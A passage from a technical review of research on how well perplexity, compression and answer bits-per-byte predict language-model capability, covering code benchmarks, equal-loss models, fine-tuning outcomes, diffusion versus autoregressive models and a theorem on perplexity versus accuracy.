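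The mathematics correlation excludes the Qwen models, which scored higher than their compression predicted. A test for memorised text suggested that they had trained on some of the benchmark questions. Excluding them is reasonable, but including them would have weakened the correlation.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted newer code models on the three coding benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used and saw no clear correlation between compression and scores. One reason was the format of the answers. On one benchmark, the program that extracts code found none in 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses.

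Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained every model briefly on 4,995 examples to teach it the answer format. After this, StarCoder2-3B gave only one empty response. They tested the models on a wider set of programming tasks and languages and measured compression on GitHub code from 2024. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956. On a logarithmic curve, the same reduction in bits corresponds to a larger gain in score for a strong model than for a weak one. The fits for individual tasks were clearly worse than the fit for the average, so even here compression predicts general coding ability better than it predicts any one skill.

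### Equal loss, different results

Two models can give a text the same probabilities and still differ internally, which matters for fine-tuning because it builds on a model's internal representations. Liu, Xie and colleagues looked for such models within one architecture family in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). Their main models fill in masked words, as diffusion models do, but only one word is masked at a time.

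The researchers generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. After training a model, they tested how well a simple classifier could use its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories. The table compares two networks of 235 million parameters and a hypothetical model whose representations are just the true probabilities of each word.

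| Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A (%) | Accuracy on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training with an added harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The two networks differ by only 0.2 per cent in perplexity but by about 7 points in accuracy on both tasks. The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy.

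This test is extreme because Liu and colleagues designed the added objective to damage later results without changing the loss, which no ordinary developer would do. But even without that objective, larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on their three kinds of generated text. Accuracy also kept improving late in training, after the loss had stopped falling.

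They trace the differences to flatness, or how little the loss changes when the model's parameters shift slightly. In another comparison of ordinary and harmful training, the ordinary network was more than twice as flat by their measure and 5.5 points more accurate. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the usual training method moves towards flatter solutions once the loss has reached its minimum.

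These effects were strongest near the lowest possible loss, which models of real text don't reach. The experiments therefore show that models with equal loss can differ in capability, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Results after fine-tuning

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, took a model with 1 billion parameters and continued its training on real text in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the mix of sources and how they filtered or labelled the text. They then fine-tuned all 50 versions on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

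For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of models, they checked whether the model with the lower perplexity before fine-tuning performed better afterwards. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense (%) | Retrieved documents (%) | From memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Perplexity on masked stretches of text | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
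| Accuracy with five solved examples, retrieved-document tasks | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing. Always choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been right in 62 to 67 per cent of pairs. The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some versions were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which makes a model worse at left-to-right prediction but can make it easier to fine-tune. Left-to-right perplexity measures only the first of these effects.

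All 50 versions have the same size and architecture, so in one sense they belong to one family. But some of the differences between them resemble the difference between autoregressive and diffusion models. Perplexity would probably have predicted capability better if the versions had differed only in size or length of training.

Longer training normally lowers perplexity, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that it can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. Its controlled experiments trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The finding is a concern for models trained on OpenWebText for a million steps, which is over 500 billion tokens.

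Fine-tuning can erase an early lead, as it did for the diffusion models on PubMed. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studies models trained on data that stays in separate places. The models' ranking by test perplexity carried over to text from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but no longer held after further training on that text.

### Uniform-state diffusion on GSM8K

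*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) trained and compared four kinds of model from different families: an autoregressive model, MDLM, Duo and Eso-LM. Duo, which appeared in compressed form in the PubMed comparison, is a uniform-state diffusion model, so it corrects random tokens instead of filling in blanks. It can revise a token several times, whereas MDLM keeps a token once it has filled it in. Eso-LM is the faster design from *Esoteric Language Models*.

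Experiments on smaller models ranked the four kinds of model by perplexity. To match the autoregressive model's loss, MDLM needed about 14 times as much computation, Duo 23 times and Eso-LM 32 times. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks without fine-tuning, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on 385,000 similar problems.

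| Model | Average of six benchmarks (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 56.9 | 62.9 |
| MDLM | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| Duo | 47.1 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | 41.1 | 33.4 |

Duo has a worse perplexity than both MDLM and the autoregressive model, yet it beat them on GSM8K. Its lead over MDLM is 7 points, or about 92 of the 1,319 test problems, which is too large to be due to the choice of problems. Its lead over the autoregressive model is 38 problems and could be due to chance. Each model was trained only once, so some of either gap might also disappear if the training were repeated.

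All four models generated their GSM8K answers from left to right, one token at a time, so Duo's advantage didn't come from generating tokens in a different order. The experiment doesn't establish what caused it, but one possibility is that learning to correct wrong tokens helps with arithmetic.

Perplexity is still somewhat informative here. Eso-LM has the worst perplexity and the worst result in both columns, and the autoregressive model leads on all six benchmarks. Duo and MDLM score almost the same on those benchmarks, although Duo needs over 60 per cent more computation to reach a given loss. Their benchmark scores also depend on how the researchers estimated each answer's likelihood, as the DUEL results for LLaDA showed.

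Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within a family of diffusion models but can mislead across families, partly because the families use different bounds on perplexity, some of which may be looser than others. Perplexity also doesn't measure speed. When they compared the quality of generated text at a given speed, the autoregressive model was best at low speeds, and Duo and Eso-LM were best at higher ones. They measured quality by generative perplexity, which has its own weaknesses.

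### Confidence and accuracy

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* gives a theoretical reason why perplexity and accuracy can part ways. Its theorem concerns a simple task in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it. It makes these assumptions:

- The model is a left-to-right transformer that meets a technical condition on how it represents positions, which holds for most methods in common use.
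- At each step, the model writes the more probable bit.
- The model never gives any bit a probability of exactly zero.
- There is an endless string α whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

Then, for any small number ε and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string β of length N that the model copies wrongly, even though

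$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

The right-hand side is only slightly above the highest log-perplexity the model could have on α, the string it copies correctly. So if the model is almost certain about α, its perplexity on β is close to 1, the best possible score.

The proof starts from an earlier result that such transformers are continuous. If an input is long enough, changing a single bit hardly changes the model's predictions. Suppose β is α with one bit flipped. Given β, the model still writes α, which is wrong in one place. That mistake can add only a limited amount to the total loss, and dividing that amount by a large enough N makes it as small as one likes.

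Suppose a model copies a string of 10,000 bits and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is 1.0010. If it gets one bit wrong, giving the correct value a probability of only 0.001, the whole copy is wrong, but perplexity rises only to 1.0017.

The paper tested this on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model became very unlikely to copy the second one correctly, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together.

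The theorem proves only that such strings exist, not how common similar failures are in natural text. Its proof depends on averaging over long sequences, whereas the paper's second argument applies even to a single prediction.

Imagine a series of questions with two possible answers each. A model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 1 − γ and is right on a share a of the questions. Its log-perplexity is

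$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

An iso-perplexity curve joins all the combinations of confidence and accuracy that give the same perplexity. If a model becomes more confident, the curve shows the accuracy it needs to keep the same perplexity. The table applies the formula to four models that each answer ten questions.

| Model | Probability given to the correct answer | Correct answers | Perplexity |
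|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 every time | 10 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.95 nine times, 0.05 once | 9 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.999 nine times, 0.001 once | 9 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.50 every time | No preference | 2.00 |

Model B has a much lower perplexity than model A, although A answers every question correctly and B makes a mistake. For B, the calculation is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{9\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.05}{10}\right) = \exp(0.346) \approx 1.41$$

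On a longer test, a model as confident as B could get 18 per cent of the questions wrong and still have a lower perplexity than A. The paper calls this kind of region an unjustified free lunch, because a hesitant but accurate model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if it becomes less accurate.

Confidence can also count against a model. Model C gives the same nine correct answers as B, but its one very confident mistake cancels the benefit of being very confident in those nine. Its perplexity is about the same as that of model D, which rates every answer equally likely.

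Perplexity correctly measures the quality of the models' probabilities in these cases, and B's probabilities are more useful than A's to someone who has to place bets. It misleads people when they read it as a measure of how often a model chooses correctly.

A real model's confidence varies from question to question, so the paper also follows a small transformer as it is trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, lower perplexity went closely with better performance (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions of the model with higher perplexity tended to do better. This is a single model on an artificial task that is difficult for transformers. But the relationship broke down on inputs unlike the training data, and zero-shot perplexity is also measured on text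 unlike the training data.

### Which words account for a difference

A model can have a lower perplexity on the correct sentence for reasons unrelated to what makes that sentence correct. Prins and colleagues, whose results on two grammar tasks are in the Penn Treebank section, ask whether a model is "perplexed for the right reason".

Each model received two nearly identical prompts, one correct and one incorrect. In one task, the correct prompt presents "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as its unambiguous counterpart. The incorrect prompt swaps the two sentences. A model passes if its perplexity is lower on the correct prompt.

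They then calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that matter, here "with" and "who had". To do this, they compared perplexity token by token and divided the differences on those words by the total difference. They checked the method on lists of nonsense words in which a single real word should account for the difference, and that word accounted for most of it.

On real sentences, the share of the shift in perplexity that came from the important words varied by task. In the ambiguity task, they accounted for most of the shift and sometimes all of it. In a task about stereotypes, they accounted for at most half, and full stops also contributed. Across tasks, this share was unrelated to accuracy, so a model could choose the correct prompt most of the time even when much of the difference in perplexity came from other words.

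Prins and colleagues infer that models rely on linguistically irrelevant cues. That may be too strong, because some spillover onto later words is normal and, as they acknowledge, a stereotype depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. They also compare prompts within each model, so the study doesn't test whether a model with lower perplexity is better.

### Measuring the likelihood of correct answers

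One remedy keeps the likelihood but changes the text. Instead of scoring a news article, researchers give the model a question and measure how many bits it needs for the correct answer:

$$\text{bits per byte of the answer} = -\frac{\log_2 p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{bytes in the answer}}$$

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/64 as the capital of Australia, and a better model gives it 1/4. If both give "Sydney" 0.4, both get the question wrong and accuracy doesn't change. But the loss on the correct answer falls from 6 bits to 2, or from 0.75 to 0.25 bits per byte. This makes the measure useful for small models, whose accuracy on difficult tasks is often no better than chance. Qin and colleagues used it on mathematics, trivia and coding questions for this reason, and again found that the results followed a single curve.

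Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the remedy on 30 benchmarks. They wanted to know when a developer can use small models to predict which training data will produce the best large model. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at 60 to 750 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did.

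Small models did this best on benchmarks with a high ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the spread of scores between models, and noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. On one set of science questions, one model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 saved versions. Switching to bits per byte of the correct answer improved decision accuracy on 90.0 per cent of the benchmarks and reduced the error in predicting a larger model's results on 73.3 per cent.

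Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by comparing small and large models on the same measure. A high value shows that the ranking is stable, but doesn't quite show that fewer bits lead to more correct answers. *DataDecide* (2025), which supplied the models, comes closer to testing that because it used likelihood-based measures in small experiments to predict benchmark results at 1 billion parameters. These measures made benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and the coding test HumanEval more than 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the computation.

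Several 2026 papers have adopted the measure. *The COUNT* (2026) uses average bits per byte on answers from 74 task set-ups as its main measure of task performance, and includes WikiText-103 among the 11 texts in a separate average for language modelling. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that bits per byte changes more smoothly than accuracy as the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, varies. Where bits per byte had a clear minimum, the batch size at that point was close to the one that gave the lowest validation loss. In *InfoLaw* (2026), task performance rose almost linearly as loss on the benchmarks themselves fell.

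The measure does not count the probability a model gives to wrong answers. If the better model in the example also raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.6, its score would be just as good. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning on MMLU lowered the loss but left accuracy at chance level. For questions with fixed options, researchers should therefore report accuracy too. The measure can also mislead for mathematics and code, where a model may give a higher probability to a correct solution that differs from the reference.

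Another remedy, used in LongPPL and the recall analysis in *Zoology*, keeps ordinary text but treats some tokens differently from others. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) weights tokens differently before averaging their losses, and reports that the weighted average correlates highly with results on six benchmarks across different model series. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions whether any average can be enough, and trains a separate network to predict future task scores from the individual token losses and the model's earlier scores.

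A combination of measures predicts which model will be better after fine-tuning more accurately than any one of them. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on both kinds of perplexity and three scores from tasks with solved examples. It chose the better model in 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, about twice as often as ordinary perplexity did. It made more mistakes when two models' results were close, as they typically are when researchers rely on perplexity to compare models.
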